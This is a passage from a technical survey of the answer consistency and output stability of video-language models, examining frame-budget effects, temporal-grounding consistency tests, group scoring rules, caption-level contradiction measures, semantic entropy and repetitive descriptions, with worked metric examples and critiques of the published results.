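- One repeat of InternVL3-8B changed 36 of 786 answers between right and wrong, which Sun and colleagues attribute to run-to-run variation. A floor of zero for one model says nothing about another.
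- Qwen3-VL gave identical answers at 128 and 256 frames. Sun and colleagues credit its ability to handle long inputs. A simpler explanation is that a clip of under two minutes has fewer than 128 frames when the program stores one per second, so both budgets delivered the same input. A tester should log how many frames the model actually received.

Sun and colleagues also tested open-ended answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares with a reference answer. On 418 MLVU questions and summaries, choosing the best budget for each item would have added 2.7 to 3.7 points to scores of about 33 to 35. On the final turns of 1,787 conversations about videos, it would have added 3.8 to 4.8 points. A larger budget lowered the score by more than two points at least once on 43% to 54% of the MLVU items and 29% to 36% of the conversations. Average scores still mostly rose with the budget,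 so gains and losses offset each other here too. But these scores also change when the model words the same fact differently, and picking the best of several varying scores always yields some gain.

Stronger models are also sensitive to the frame budget, at least in their average accuracy. Of five models in *DataVista*, GPT-5 was the most accurate with 8 and 16 frames, and Gemini-3.1-Pro was the most accurate with 32 and 50. When *VideoOdyssey* doubled the budget from 64 to 128 frames, Qwen3-VL-235B gained 2.5 points and Gemini-3-Flash lost 1.3.

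The frame budget can also affect the scores a model gives when it acts as a judge. *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated videos of laboratory procedures, had two models score the same videos at different frame rates. The average score from GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 22.6 at two frames per second to 35.2 at eight, while the average from Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed between 34.5 and 36.3. The same three video generators ranked highest in every case.

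None of these averages shows how many individual results changed. Publishing the counts takes little space. For example, *MetaSampling* (2026), which presents a method for choosing frames from long videos, reports that changing one of the method's settings from 12 frames to 4 gave 29 wins, 30 losses and 780 ties. The net change was 0.12 points, but 7% of the questions switched between right and wrong.

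### Different frames are different evidence

The main objection to all these tests is that some changes in the model's answers are justified. Even a careful person could answer differently if only one set of frames showed the cup being put down. On this view, a 20% disagreement rate measures how much the frames differ, and the model may have made no errors.

Some of the results support the objection. Disagreement is highest on long videos with few frames, where two grids are most likely to show different events. Sun and colleagues also examined 69 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly with fewer frames but incorrectly with 64 evenly spaced frames. A different selection of 64 frames restored the correct answer on 20 of them. The other 49 answers stayed wrong with all three selections tested, so missing frames are a less likely explanation for those.

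The objection is weaker if most questions can be answered from almost any frames. In *TempCore*, Ok and Lee (2025) tested this on six benchmarks with eight models of up to eight billion parameters. They used an image-text model to score how well each frame matched the question and its correct answer, then gave each video model the 32 best-matching frames and, separately, the 32 worst-matching. The best-matching frames raised average accuracy by 10.2 points on long-video benchmarks but by only 3.5 points on short-video benchmarks.

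Ok and Lee also scored each question by subtracting accuracy with the worst frames from accuracy with the best and averaging the difference over the models. By their cut-off, the choice of frames clearly helped on only 5.6% of MVBench questions and 36.0% of MLVU questions, with the other benchmarks in between. By comparison, moving the grid changed 11.2% of Qwen2.5-VL's consensus answers on MVBench. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different budgets and models, but it suggests that some answers changed even on questions that did not depend much on the choice of frames.

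However, opposite changes cancel out in their score, as they do in ordinary accuracy. If the better frames turn four models from wrong to right and the other four from right to wrong, the question scores zero and counts as one where frames don't matter. The true share of questions on which the frames affect at least one model is therefore higher than these percentages, by an unknown amount.

Zhu and colleagues ran several controls that bear on the objection, including one that compares moving the grid with other ways of choosing new frames. For Qwen2.5-VL, two random selections of eight frames gave different consensus answers on 24.2% of questions. Two jittered grids, which appear to take one random frame from each cell, gave different answers on 19.0%. The 20.1% from moving the grid is therefore typical of changing the frames in general.

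Another control measures how different the frames look. If new evidence drove the changes, answers should change more often when the two grids look less alike. The correlation between visual difference and answer changes was only 0.13. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the measure compares the overall distribution of pixel values in each frame and could easily miss a small object such as a cup.

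The most informative control compared two consensus votes, each based on a separate set of five option orders. With the frames unchanged, the votes disagreed on about 19% of questions. When they also came from different offsets, they disagreed on 25% to 28%. Changing the frames therefore added 6 to 9 points to an already large disagreement. Many of the answers that change with the frames are probably ones where no option has a clear lead, so almost any change to the input would change the answer.

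These controls show that the changes are not machine noise and that weak preferences probably contribute to them, but they cannot identify which individual changes were justified. For that, a person who knows the correct answer to each question would have to check whether each set of frames contains enough information to reach it.

| Which frames are sufficient | What a changed answer indicates |
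|---|---|
| Both sets | The model is inconsistent |
| Only one set | The sampler missed the evidence |
| Neither set | The model is guessing |

Sun and colleagues inspected frames in this way for only 12 questions. One was about a clock reading 6:00, and an earlier frame showing 5:59 appeared to have misled the model. A full check would be feasible. With 600 questions and 20% disagreement, it would mean inspecting about 120 changed answers, with 16 frames each, plus a similar number of unchanged ones to estimate how often both sets of frames are sufficient.

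A test that moves the frames also needs some changes that should alter the answer. Reversing the frame order is an easy way to do this, since it turns a person moving downwards into one moving upwards, yet Shin and colleagues note that models often give the same answer to both versions.

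## Checking a model's answers against each other

The tests so far ask a model the same question several times. A tester can also ask different questions about one video and check whether the answers could all be true together. If a model answers that the person in a 24-second clip put down the cup between the 13th and the 14th second, it should also answer that the person put something down in the second half of the clip, and that the claim "the person never let go of the cup" is false.

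If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so a tester can detect errors without an answer key. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Temporal Logic Consistency in Video-Language Models through Cross-Modal Attention Discriminability*, built a simple test of this kind. Each item has eight yes/no questions about which of two events came first, using events with a clear order, such as opening a refrigerator and eating leftovers. The questions use "earlier than", "later than", "before" and "after", each with the events in both orders. The true order of the events determines all eight answers, four of which should be "yes". A model that always says "yes" therefore contradicts itself. A model that answers at random has a 1 in 128 chance of giving consistent answers, because only two of the 256 possible sets are consistent. One of those two sets puts the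 events in the wrong order, so the tester still needs an answer key to know whether consistent answers are true.

### Locating an event and then confirming it

Besides rewording descriptions and moving events, Jung and colleagues make the model check its own answers. They first ask it to locate an event and score the answer by intersection over union (IoU), which is the time shared by the model's span and the true span divided by the total time the two cover. Suppose the event runs from 10 to 20 seconds and the model's answer is 12 to 24. The spans share 8 seconds and together cover 14, so the IoU is 8/14, or 0.57. An answer counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

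The model then faces four kinds of follow-up:

- **Reworded description.** The model locates the event again from three rewordings. Each new span should match the model's own first answer.
- **Moved event.** A program moves the frames of the event to another place in the video, and the model should name the new time. The old and new times overlap by only 20% on average.
- **Check of the whole event.** The model has to say whether the event happens within the span it named. Half the descriptions keep the original meaning and half change a detail. Some questions ask whether the event is missing, so "yes" is not always the right reply to a true description.
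- **Check of the parts.** If the description is "A young girl is outside raking leaves out of the backyard", the model has to answer questions such as "Is a young girl outside?" and "Is she inside the house?"

A model can pass on the reworded description without finding the event again. In the example above, suppose the second answer is 15 to 27 seconds. It overlaps the first answer for 9 of the 15 seconds the two cover together, an IoU of 0.60, but it overlaps the event for only 5 of 17 seconds, an IoU of 0.29.

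The researchers built their two datasets from two older collections of videos of everyday activities, taking 500 videos from each. Charades-CON has 707 pairs of a description and a time span, from videos that average 31 seconds. ActivityNet-CON has 1,422 pairs, from videos that average 132 seconds. The researchers left out descriptions of fewer than five words and events shorter than five seconds. They also left out events that fill more than 70% of the video, because a model could locate those by giving the whole video as its answer. The 70% limit is rather loose, because the same answer for an event that fills 60% of a video has an IoU of 0.60 and still counts as correct.

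GPT-4o-mini, a language model, wrote the rewordings and the yes/no questions. People rated 2,100 of these sentences on how well they served their purpose. They gave 92.2% the top rating and 6.4% the middle one, and the remaining 1.4% failed.

Scoring only the events that the model first located correctly also matters for the yes/no checks. If a model gives the wrong ten seconds for an event and then answers "no" when asked whether the event happens there, its two answers contradict each other, but the second is correct.

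The drawback is that each model is scored on a different set of events, because only the events it located count. VideoChat2 located 7.2% of the Charades-CON events, or about 51, while Gemini 1.5 Flash located 34.6%, or about 245. VideoChat2's 51 events were probably among the easiest. Jung and colleagues therefore also report each score as a share of all events. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the 71.7% on moved events becomes 0.346 × 0.717, or 24.8%.

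### Results for the models of 2023 and 2024

The table gives results on Charades-CON for six of the ten models. The first column of figures is a percentage of all events, and the others are percentages of the events that the model initially located.

| Model | Located at first | Reworded | Moved | Whole-event checks | Part checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA | 14.2 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
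| VTimeLLM | 27.3 | 83.2 | 26.9 | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| TimeChat | 30.5 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| VTG-LLM | 26.0 | 62.1 | 32.0 | 23.1 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.5 | 74.3 | 32.8 | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 70.8 |

The eight open models handled rewording fairly well, but they kept only 8.8% to 37.6% of their correct answers when the event moved. When checking their own answers, most scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. Three scored exactly 50.0% on the questions about parts, as would a model that gives the same reply to every question if half the correct answers are "yes". VTG-LLM scored far below 50% because it often replied to yes/no questions with times.

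Many of the models' answers hardly changed when the event was moved. The time spans that VideoChat2 gave for the original and edited videos had an average IoU of 0.77, and the average for Video-LLaVA was 0.80. A model that followed every event to its new position would average roughly 0.2, and Gemini 1.5 Flash came closest, with 0.36. Moving an event also leaves cuts in the video, which might cause a model to answer wrongly. A useful control would move other parts of the video and leave the event where it was.

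The 0.5 threshold makes it easier for models to pass by naming long spans. If a 40-second event moves from 10–50 seconds to 35–75 seconds, a model that answers "0 to 75 seconds" both times has an IoU of 40/75, or 0.53, with each position, so it passes without tracking the move. This may explain an odd result on ActivityNet-CON, where Video-LLaMA appeared to follow 56.8% of the events. With a threshold of 0.7 for the moved event, the figure fell to 12.5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's figure fell less, from 65.6% to 39.2%.

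All these models are now history, and their scores say little about current ones.

### Two ways of training for consistency

Ordinary fine-tuning on temporal grounding made TimeChat much better at locating events but not at answering the follow-ups. Jung and colleagues therefore introduced verification tuning (VTune), which adds training examples in which the model must verify a claim and correct it if necessary. Some examples change the event, for instance from cooking to eating dinner. Others keep the event but give the wrong time. For example, when asked whether a person starts cooking between 0 and 10 seconds, the model should reply that this happens from 12.4 to 27.0 seconds.

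Li and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model. A language model has many attention heads, which determine how much weight each word gives to each part of the input. In TimeChat, a few heads in the middle layers give unusually high weight to the video. The researchers found that the share of this weight on the correct time span had a correlation of 0.48 with how well the model handled reworded descriptions and moved events.

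To test whether the attention causes the consistency, Li and colleagues forced these heads in a fine-tuned TimeChat to attend only to the correct time span. The share of attention weight on the correct span rose from 0.30 to 0.86, but success on moved events rose only from 45.8% to 47.7%, and the share of events located at first fell from 75.3% to 73.3%. This is evidence of a small effect at most. The researchers argue that the rest of the model could not adapt without retraining.

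Their training method, temporally conditioned attention sharpening (TCAS), makes these heads separate relevant moments from irrelevant ones more clearly. For each word, it splits the moments of the video into those with above-average weight and those with below-average weight. It then adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = max(0, m + highest weight below the average − lowest weight above the average)

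Suppose the weights on four moments are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the margin m is 0.2. The average weight is 0.25, which puts 0.40 and 0.30 in one group and 0.20 and 0.10 in the other. The penalty is 0.2 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.10, and it disappears once the gap between the groups reaches 0.2. Computing the penalty doesn't require knowing which moments are correct, so the penalty alone could just as well sharpen attention on the wrong ones. The ordinary training objective has to prevent that.

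The table shows how TimeChat performed on Charades-CON after each kind of training. As before, all columns after the first are based on the events TimeChat initially located.

| Training | Located at first | Reworded | Moved | Whole-event checks | Part checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8 | 91.3 | 18.9 | 30.0 | 46.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with TCAS | 66.2 | 91.3 | 51.1 | 56.3 | 47.4 |
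| VTune | 76.2 | 90.8 | 47.5 | 58.8 | 55.7 |
| VTune with TCAS | 83.3 | 90.1 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 61.0 |

VTune more than doubled TimeChat's success on moved events. Most of that gain came from the examples with a wrong time, and without them the success rate was 20.4%. But VTune used about 99,000 training examples, while ordinary fine-tuning used 12,400, so part of the gain could come from the extra training. VTune also did not help every model. Video-LLaMA followed 37.6% of its located events before any fine-tuning and 20.0% after VTune, although it located far more events to begin with.

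The results on the whole-event checks are also disappointing. TimeChat answered only 58.8% of the yes/no questions correctly, even after VTune had trained it on very similar ones.

Adding TCAS to ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rate on moved events from 18.9% to 51.1%. Adding it to VTune left that rate unchanged, so the higher overall score on moved events came from initially locating more of them. On ActivityNet-CON, adding TCAS to ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on whole-event checks from 34.5% to 63.3% but lowered the success rate on moved events from 29.9% to 27.3%.

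The gains also depend on the settings. VTune alone scored 36.2% on moved events, measured as a share of the whole dataset. Li and colleagues list nine combinations of settings with TCAS, which scored between 34.4% and 41.5%, and three did worse than VTune alone. They compared these settings on Charades-CON itself, so the headline result may be slightly too high.

They also tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After ordinary fine-tuning, its answers to reworded descriptions were consistent for 62.0% of the events it had located, and TCAS raised this to 67.5%. That is still lower than the scores of most of the older models in the earlier table, though Qwen2.5-VL received only 16 frames per video.

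### Two videos and two questions

Another test changes whether an event happens, rather than when. In *CCTVBench*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) started from 305 real videos of traffic accidents. For each one, they used a world model, a program that generates video of how a scene might unfold, to make a second version that begins the same way but has no accident.

They then wrote 1,776 pairs of questions with the help of GPT-5. In each pair, one question describes what really happened in the accident and the other describes something plausible but false. For example, the white car might have run into the back of the van. A consistent model should then answer as follows:

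| | Accident video | Video without the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Does the white car run into the back of the van? | Yes | No |
| Does the van run into the back of the white car? | No | No |

The model gets credit only if all four answers are right:

QuadAcc = (number of question pairs with all four answers right) / (number of question pairs)

A model that always answers "no" gets 75% of the individual questions right but has a QuadAcc of zero. Random guessing gives a QuadAcc of 1/16, or 6.25%. The benchmark also reports balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on those where "no" is correct. Always answering "no" and guessing at random both give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

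| Model | Balanced accuracy | QuadAcc |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 70.4% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.5% | 12.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.3% | 10.7% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 57.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite have the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-5 mini gets all four answers in a group right much more often. Phi-4-Multimodal does better than guessing on single questions but worse than guessing on groups of four. These are small or mid-sized models from 2025, so the flagship models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

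GPT-5 mini rejected the false description in both videos 87.1% of the time. But it changed its answer to the true description from "yes" to "no" only 29.1% of the time, though it should do so whenever the accident disappears. It got both answers right for the accident video on 56.6% of question pairs. So on at least 27.5% of the pairs, it must have said "yes" to the true description in both videos, reporting an accident in the video that had none.

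If success on the two videos were independent, GPT-5 mini would get all four answers right on 31.4% of the pairs (0.566 × 0.555), but it does so on only 25.9%. The model is therefore less likely to be right about one video when it is right about the other. We would expect this if the wording of a question often decided the answer and the video had little influence.

The videos without an accident all come from one world model, and a visible flaw in them could give the answer away. To check this, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell generated videos from real ones, and it was right only 53.6% of the time. They also say that some questions may still be ambiguous. The open models answered one question at a time, but the commercial models appear to have received all the questions about a video together, which could have made it easier for them to avoid contradictions. The published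 95% interval for GPT-5 mini, 24.3% to 27.4%, looks too narrow. Even 1,776 independent pairs would give a margin of about 2 points either way, and these pairs are not fully independent because several share each video.

The same study uses the paired videos to improve the answers. At each step, the program compares the model's scores for the next token on the two videos and exaggerates the difference. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's QuadAcc from 10.7% to 18.6%. However, the method requires both a video with the accident and a matching one without it, and a person asking about a single clip has only one of the two.

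### Group scores in Video-MME-v2

*Video-MME-v2* has four questions on each of 800 videos, each with eight options, and scores the four together. It uses two kinds of group. In a consistency group, the four questions cover different sides of one skill. For a fitness video, one question might ask about the order of the exercises and another about the order of movements within a single exercise. If N of the four answers are right, the group scores

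S = (N / 4)²

A model with three right answers gets (3/4)² = 0.5625 for the group, compared with 0.75 under ordinary accuracy.

| Right answers out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Group score | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |

In a coherence group, the questions follow a chain of reasoning. For a film in which a character fakes his death, the questions cover the signs that he died, the details that don't fit, the purpose of the deception and finally the conclusion. Only the right answers before the first mistake count. A model that gets the first, third and fourth questions right gets credit only for the first, on the grounds that it reached the later answers without the step that supports them.

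With subtitles or audio, Gemini 3 Pro had an ordinary accuracy of 66.1% and an overall group score of 49.4. *Video-MME-v2* presents this gap as evidence that even the best models often fail to answer related questions consistently. But squaring lowers the score of any model that makes mistakes, however those mistakes are distributed. If a model gets each question right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score on consistency groups is

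p² + p(1 − p) / 4

The next table puts each model's overall accuracy into this formula and compares the result with its actual score on consistency groups.

| | Accuracy | Expected if answers are independent | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9% | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking mode | 55.9% | 37.4 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.1 | 37.4 |
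| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 10.3 | 9.9 |

The match is very close, even though the accuracies cover both kinds of group. The scores on consistency groups therefore add little information beyond accuracy. The same is true of the ratio of group score to accuracy, which *Video-MME-v2* uses as a measure of robustness. If answers are independent, the ratio for a consistency group is (1 + 3p) / 4, so it rises automatically with accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro, that formula gives 74.6%, and the published ratio is 74.7%.

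These groups measure how evenly a model's knowledge covers a skill, whereas the groups in CCTVBench can expose real contradictions. A model that knows the order of the exercises but gets the movements within one exercise wrong has given one false answer, but its two answers don't contradict each other.

Group scores can still distinguish models that have similar accuracy. *RAVEN-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to 1,200 four-option questions about 100 events, each filmed from an aircraft with both an ordinary and an infrared camera. Its score for an ordered chain of questions is the number of right answers before the first mistake, divided by the length of the chain.

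| Model | Accuracy | Consistency groups | Ordered chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.6 | 36.8 | 30.2 |
| UniRS | 47.0 | 37.2 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 30.6 | 22.8 |

UniRS, a model built for satellite and aerial images, is barely more accurate than GPT-5.4 but scores 6.6 points higher on consistency groups and 10.6 points higher on chains, because its correct answers fall in the same groups more often. The test covers only 100 events, so this result needs confirmation on more footage. People who answered a subset of the questions also scored lower on chains (69.6) than on accuracy (82.3), so a model's drop between the two scores does not by itself indicate a special weakness.

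### How group scoring treats partial knowledge

An all-or-nothing rule goes further than squaring and gives credit only for a perfect group. Here is how the three rules would score three imaginary models on groups of four questions:

| Right answers | Accuracy | Squared score | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in every group | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| Three in every group | 75% | 56% | 0% |
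| Four in three-quarters of the groups, none in the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The all-or-nothing rule gives a model no credit for a group of four questions whether it answers one or three correctly. It can also make steady gains in accuracy look sudden. If answers are independent, a model with 50% accuracy gets all four right in 6% of groups, compared with 24% at 70% accuracy and 66% at 90%.

Whether the all-correct rule is too harsh depends on how the questions are linked. In CCTVBench, a model that reports the same accident in both videos, when only one shows it, has not detected the accident, so its right answer for the accident video deserves little credit. The same reasoning supports the rule for reordered options, since the question is about the same fact in every order. When the questions are about separate facts, a model that gets one wrong still deserves credit for the others it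 gets right.

Errors in the answer key also distort scores more under a strict rule. When independent auditors checked RAVEN-Bench, they disagreed with 3.5% of the answer keys, which the researchers then reviewed. If 3.5% of a benchmark's keys were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 13% of groups of four would contain at least one wrong key, and even a perfect model would fail those groups. In an ordered chain, an error in the first key removes the credit for the whole group.

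A benchmark can let readers choose a scoring rule by publishing the share of groups with zero, one, two, three and four right answers. Those five numbers are enough to calculate ordinary accuracy, the squared score and the all-or-nothing score. For ordered chains, it can publish the share of groups in which the first mistake comes at each step.

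## Measuring the stability of free-form descriptions

With multiple choice, a program can easily tell whether two answers are the same. When a model describes a clip in its own words, it rarely writes the same text twice, so exact matching would count almost every pair of long descriptions as a disagreement. Counting shared words doesn't solve the problem either. Here are three descriptions of the cup clip:

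- The man puts down the cup.
- The man picks up the cup.
- He sets a mug on the table.

The second description shares four of its six words with the first but contradicts it. The third shares only "the" with the first but could describe the same action. Word-overlap scores, such as those Sun and colleagues used to study frame budgets, can therefore change when the meaning doesn't, so a tester needs to compare the claims in the texts.

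### Splitting captions into claims

A language model can judge long captions by splitting them into claims and checking each one. *NOAH* (2025) splits captions into events and compares them with annotated events. It reports the share of captions with at least one invented or missing event, and the shares of individual events that are invented or missing. *ARGUS* checks each sentence of a caption against a human-written caption, then reverses the comparison to find what the model left out.

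Both benchmarks measure factuality, but the same procedure can measure stability if the second text is another caption by the same model. Suppose that two runs on the cup clip give these captions:

1. "A man in a kitchen takes some food and puts down a cup. He is alone."
2. "A man in a kitchen takes some food and picks up a cup. It is sunny."

The first caption contains four claims. The second supports two of them (the kitchen and the food), contradicts one (the cup) and doesn't mention one (that he is alone). One of the three claims that both captions address is contradicted, so the contradiction rate is 33%. The unmentioned claim belongs in a separate count, because two captions can describe different details and both be right.

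This distinction matters in *ARGUS*, where about two-thirds of the errors counted as hallucinations neither matched nor contradicted the human caption. When 26 volunteers checked the judge's verdicts against the videos, they agreed with 91% of them on average. Most disagreements were about visual details that the judge had marked as hallucinations but the volunteers accepted.

### Asking every caption the same questions

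Another approach is to write the questions in advance. *VCapsBench* (2025) has 109,796 yes/no questions about 5,677 videos, or about 19 per video. They cover 21 subjects, such as actions, colors and camera movement. A language model reads a caption without seeing the video and answers "yes", "no" or "unanswerable" to each question. If P answers match the annotated answer, N conflict with it and U are unanswerable, the three scores are

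accuracy = P / (P + N + U)

inconsistency rate = N / (P + N)

coverage = (P + N) / (P + N + U)

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, its own captions covered 86.5% of the questions and had an inconsistency rate of 14.6%. LLaVA-Video-7B's captions covered 54.7% and had a rate of 17.5%. The coverage comparison may favor Gemini, because the annotators used its captions to help write the questions.

Despite its name, the inconsistency rate is an error rate, because it compares captions with the annotated facts rather than with captions from other runs. A model that wrote the same wrong caption every time would have a high inconsistency rate, and one that mentioned only what was obvious could have a rate near zero.

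To measure consistency, a tester can ask the same questions of two captions by the same model and compare the answers. For the two captions above, this would give:

| Question | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the man in a kitchen? | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Does he put down a cup? | Yes | No | Contradiction |
| Is he alone? | Yes | Unanswerable | Different coverage |

Fixed questions avoid the variation from splitting each text into claims, but they miss contradictions about anything they don't cover. The tester should also include plenty of questions whose correct answer is "no", because a set with mostly "yes" answers, like the one in *VCapsBench*, favors a judge that tends to answer "yes".

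### Grouping short answers by meaning

When the answers are only a sentence or two long, a program can group them by meaning. A common rule puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "He put down a cup" and "He set a cup down" belong together. "He put something down" goes in a different group because it doesn't imply that the object was a cup.

Suppose a model answers the cup question ten times at a temperature above zero. Six answers mean that the person put down the cup, three that he tidied the blanket and one that he took the box. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

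H = −Σ_g p_g ln p_g = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

Here p_g is the share of answers in group g. The entropy is 0 when all the answers have the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. Exact matching would also give 2.30 if no two answers used exactly the same words. The maximum depends on the number of answers, so a tester should compare entropies only when they come from the same number of runs.

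Once the answers are grouped, the tester can treat each group as an option and use the multiple-choice scores. The pair agreement in this example is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2) / 90 = 0.40. Grouping works badly for long captions because two of them almost never imply each other in full. Nearly every caption would form its own group, and the entropy would be near its maximum even for a fairly stable model.

*VideoHEDGE* (Gautam, Midoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of variation can reveal wrong answers. The study used 490 soccer clips, each three to six seconds long, and three models with seven billion parameters. Each model answered once at a low temperature and then several times at a high temperature. Half of the high-temperature answers were about the original clip, and half were about versions with added noise and altered brightness, contrast and color. A language model labeled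 answers right or wrong by comparing them with a reference answer.

The table shows how well three scores separated wrong answers from right ones on free-form questions. Each number is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Entropy on clean clips | Share of clean-clip answers outside the first answer's group | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
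| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.595 | 0.579 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B fine-tuned on soccer | 0.514 | 0.512 | 0.631 |

The first two scores use only the clean clips and did little better than chance. The third, vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), also uses the altered clips and did somewhat better, though not in every setting. VASE scored 0.470 for Qwen2-VL when the task was to name the main event and the program grouped answers by a measure of sentence similarity that takes less computation.

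VASE starts from the shares of answers in each group for the clean clips, s_clean, and for the altered clips, s_noisy:

VASE = H(softmax(s_clean + (s_clean − s_noisy)))

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Gautam and colleagues describe VASE as high when the answers are both uncertain and unstable, but it can fall when the answers become less stable. For example, if the clean shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the altered clips give the same shares, VASE is 1.08. If the altered clips instead give shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, VASE falls to 1.01.

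VASE can rise when the altered clips produce answers with a new meaning. Some of its advantage may therefore come from searching twice as many answers for distinct meanings rather than from altering the video. A useful control would replace the answers about the altered clips with a second batch about the clean clip, just as a test of option order needs a baseline from re-running the question with the order unchanged.

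### Repetition within a single description

Instability can also appear within a single description, when the model gets stuck repeating itself. Cao and colleagues measure this repetition with three scores based on n-grams, which are phrases of L consecutive tokens. A text of M tokens contains M − L + 1 such phrases.

- **Repetition rate** is the share of texts in which at least one five-token phrase appears more than once.
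- **Repetition intensity** is 1 − (number of distinct phrases) / (M − L + 1), averaged over the texts. They use L = 1, which makes it the share of tokens that repeat an earlier one.
- **Information entropy** is −(1 / log₂ N) Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i, averaged over the texts. N is the number of phrases in the text, and p_i is the share of them that are the i-th distinct phrase. They again use L = 1, and lower values mean more repetition.

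If a model writes "the man walks" three times in a row and each word is one token, the text has nine tokens but only three distinct ones, so its repetition intensity is 1 − 3/9 = 0.67. The phrase "the man walks the man" starts at the first word and again at the fourth, so the text counts toward the repetition rate. Each distinct word makes up a third of the text, so the text's entropy is log₂ 3 / log₂ 9 = 0.5. A text with no repeated words would have an intensity of 0 and an entropy of 1.

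Cao and colleagues had ten models describe 10,000 videos of up to three minutes, using greedy decoding. These are the repetition rates with 8 and 32 frames:

| Model | 8 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8% | 11% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9% | 7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | 11% | 9% (24 frames) |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 13% | 15% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 15% | 18% (24 frames) |
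| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 18% | 29% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, video data only | 63% | 58% |
| Molmo2-8B | 65% | 72% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 91% | 82% |

Most of these repetitions are mild. With 32 frames, 82% of ShareGPT4Video's descriptions repeated a five-token phrase, but only 11% used the same one more than four times. The model also kept writing until it reached the 1,024-token output limit in 17% of its descriptions. A description can reach the limit without repeating the same phrase many times. Molmo2 reached it in 23% of its descriptions, but only 9% used any phrase more than four times.

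The repetition rate also depends heavily on length. Cao and colleagues found that 25.7% of the captions used to train LLaVA-Video repeated a five-token phrase within the first 150 words, while 86.4% of the captions long enough to test at 300 words did so within that length. Anyone comparing a terse model with a wordy one should therefore cut the models' descriptions to the same length first.

### How frame changes affect repetition

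Cao and colleagues also added, removed or replaced one or two frames, reversed the frames, or shuffled them. On average, these changes raised LLaVA-Video-7B's repetition rate by 78% to 205%, depending on the number of frames. The original rate was low, so the 133% increase with eight frames took it from 3% to about 7%. In their breakdown by type of change, adding or removing one frame raised the rate by 8 percentage points and reversing the frames raised it by 3, while shuffling lowered it by 1. Someone could also choose such changes deliberately to make a model repeat itself.

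Further tests on 800 videos separated the effect of inserting or removing frames from that of the number of frames. LLaVA-Video-7B's repetition rate was 8% with the original 32 frames and 18% after the researchers inserted two extra frames at random positions. With 34 evenly spaced frames it was 10%, so the extra frames disrupted the description mainly because of their positions. Removing two frames gave a rate of 10%, compared with 14% for 30 evenly spaced frames, so removal had no harmful effect beyond the change in sampling.

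Cao and colleagues suggest that repetition increases when a change to the video disrupts the connection between neighboring frames. Across eight types of change, they cite a correlation of 0.81 between the difference in how similar neighboring frames look to the model and the difference in repetition. But a positive correlation means that repetition rose less when similarity fell more, which is the opposite of what their explanation predicts. The correlation also depends almost entirely on shuffling. When shuffling is excluded, their published values give a correlation of −0.17.

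Another experiment supports the explanation better. Replacing two of the 32 frames with frames from another video raised the repetition rate from 8% to 17%, while blurring, masking or otherwise degrading the same two frames raised it by at most 2 percentage points. All five models tested also repeated themselves less when given 16 copies of one frame than when given 16 different frames, so repetition is not just a response to repetitive video.

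### Repetition and accuracy

A model's tendency to repeat itself is a poor predictor of how well it answers multiple-choice questions. Cao and colleagues compared two versions of LLaVA-Video-7B on the same clips and split the questions by whether the model's description of the clip was repetitive.

| Version | Accuracy when the description was not repetitive | Accuracy when it was repetitive |
|---|---|---|
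| Standard | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Trained on video data only | 84.7% | 84.9% |

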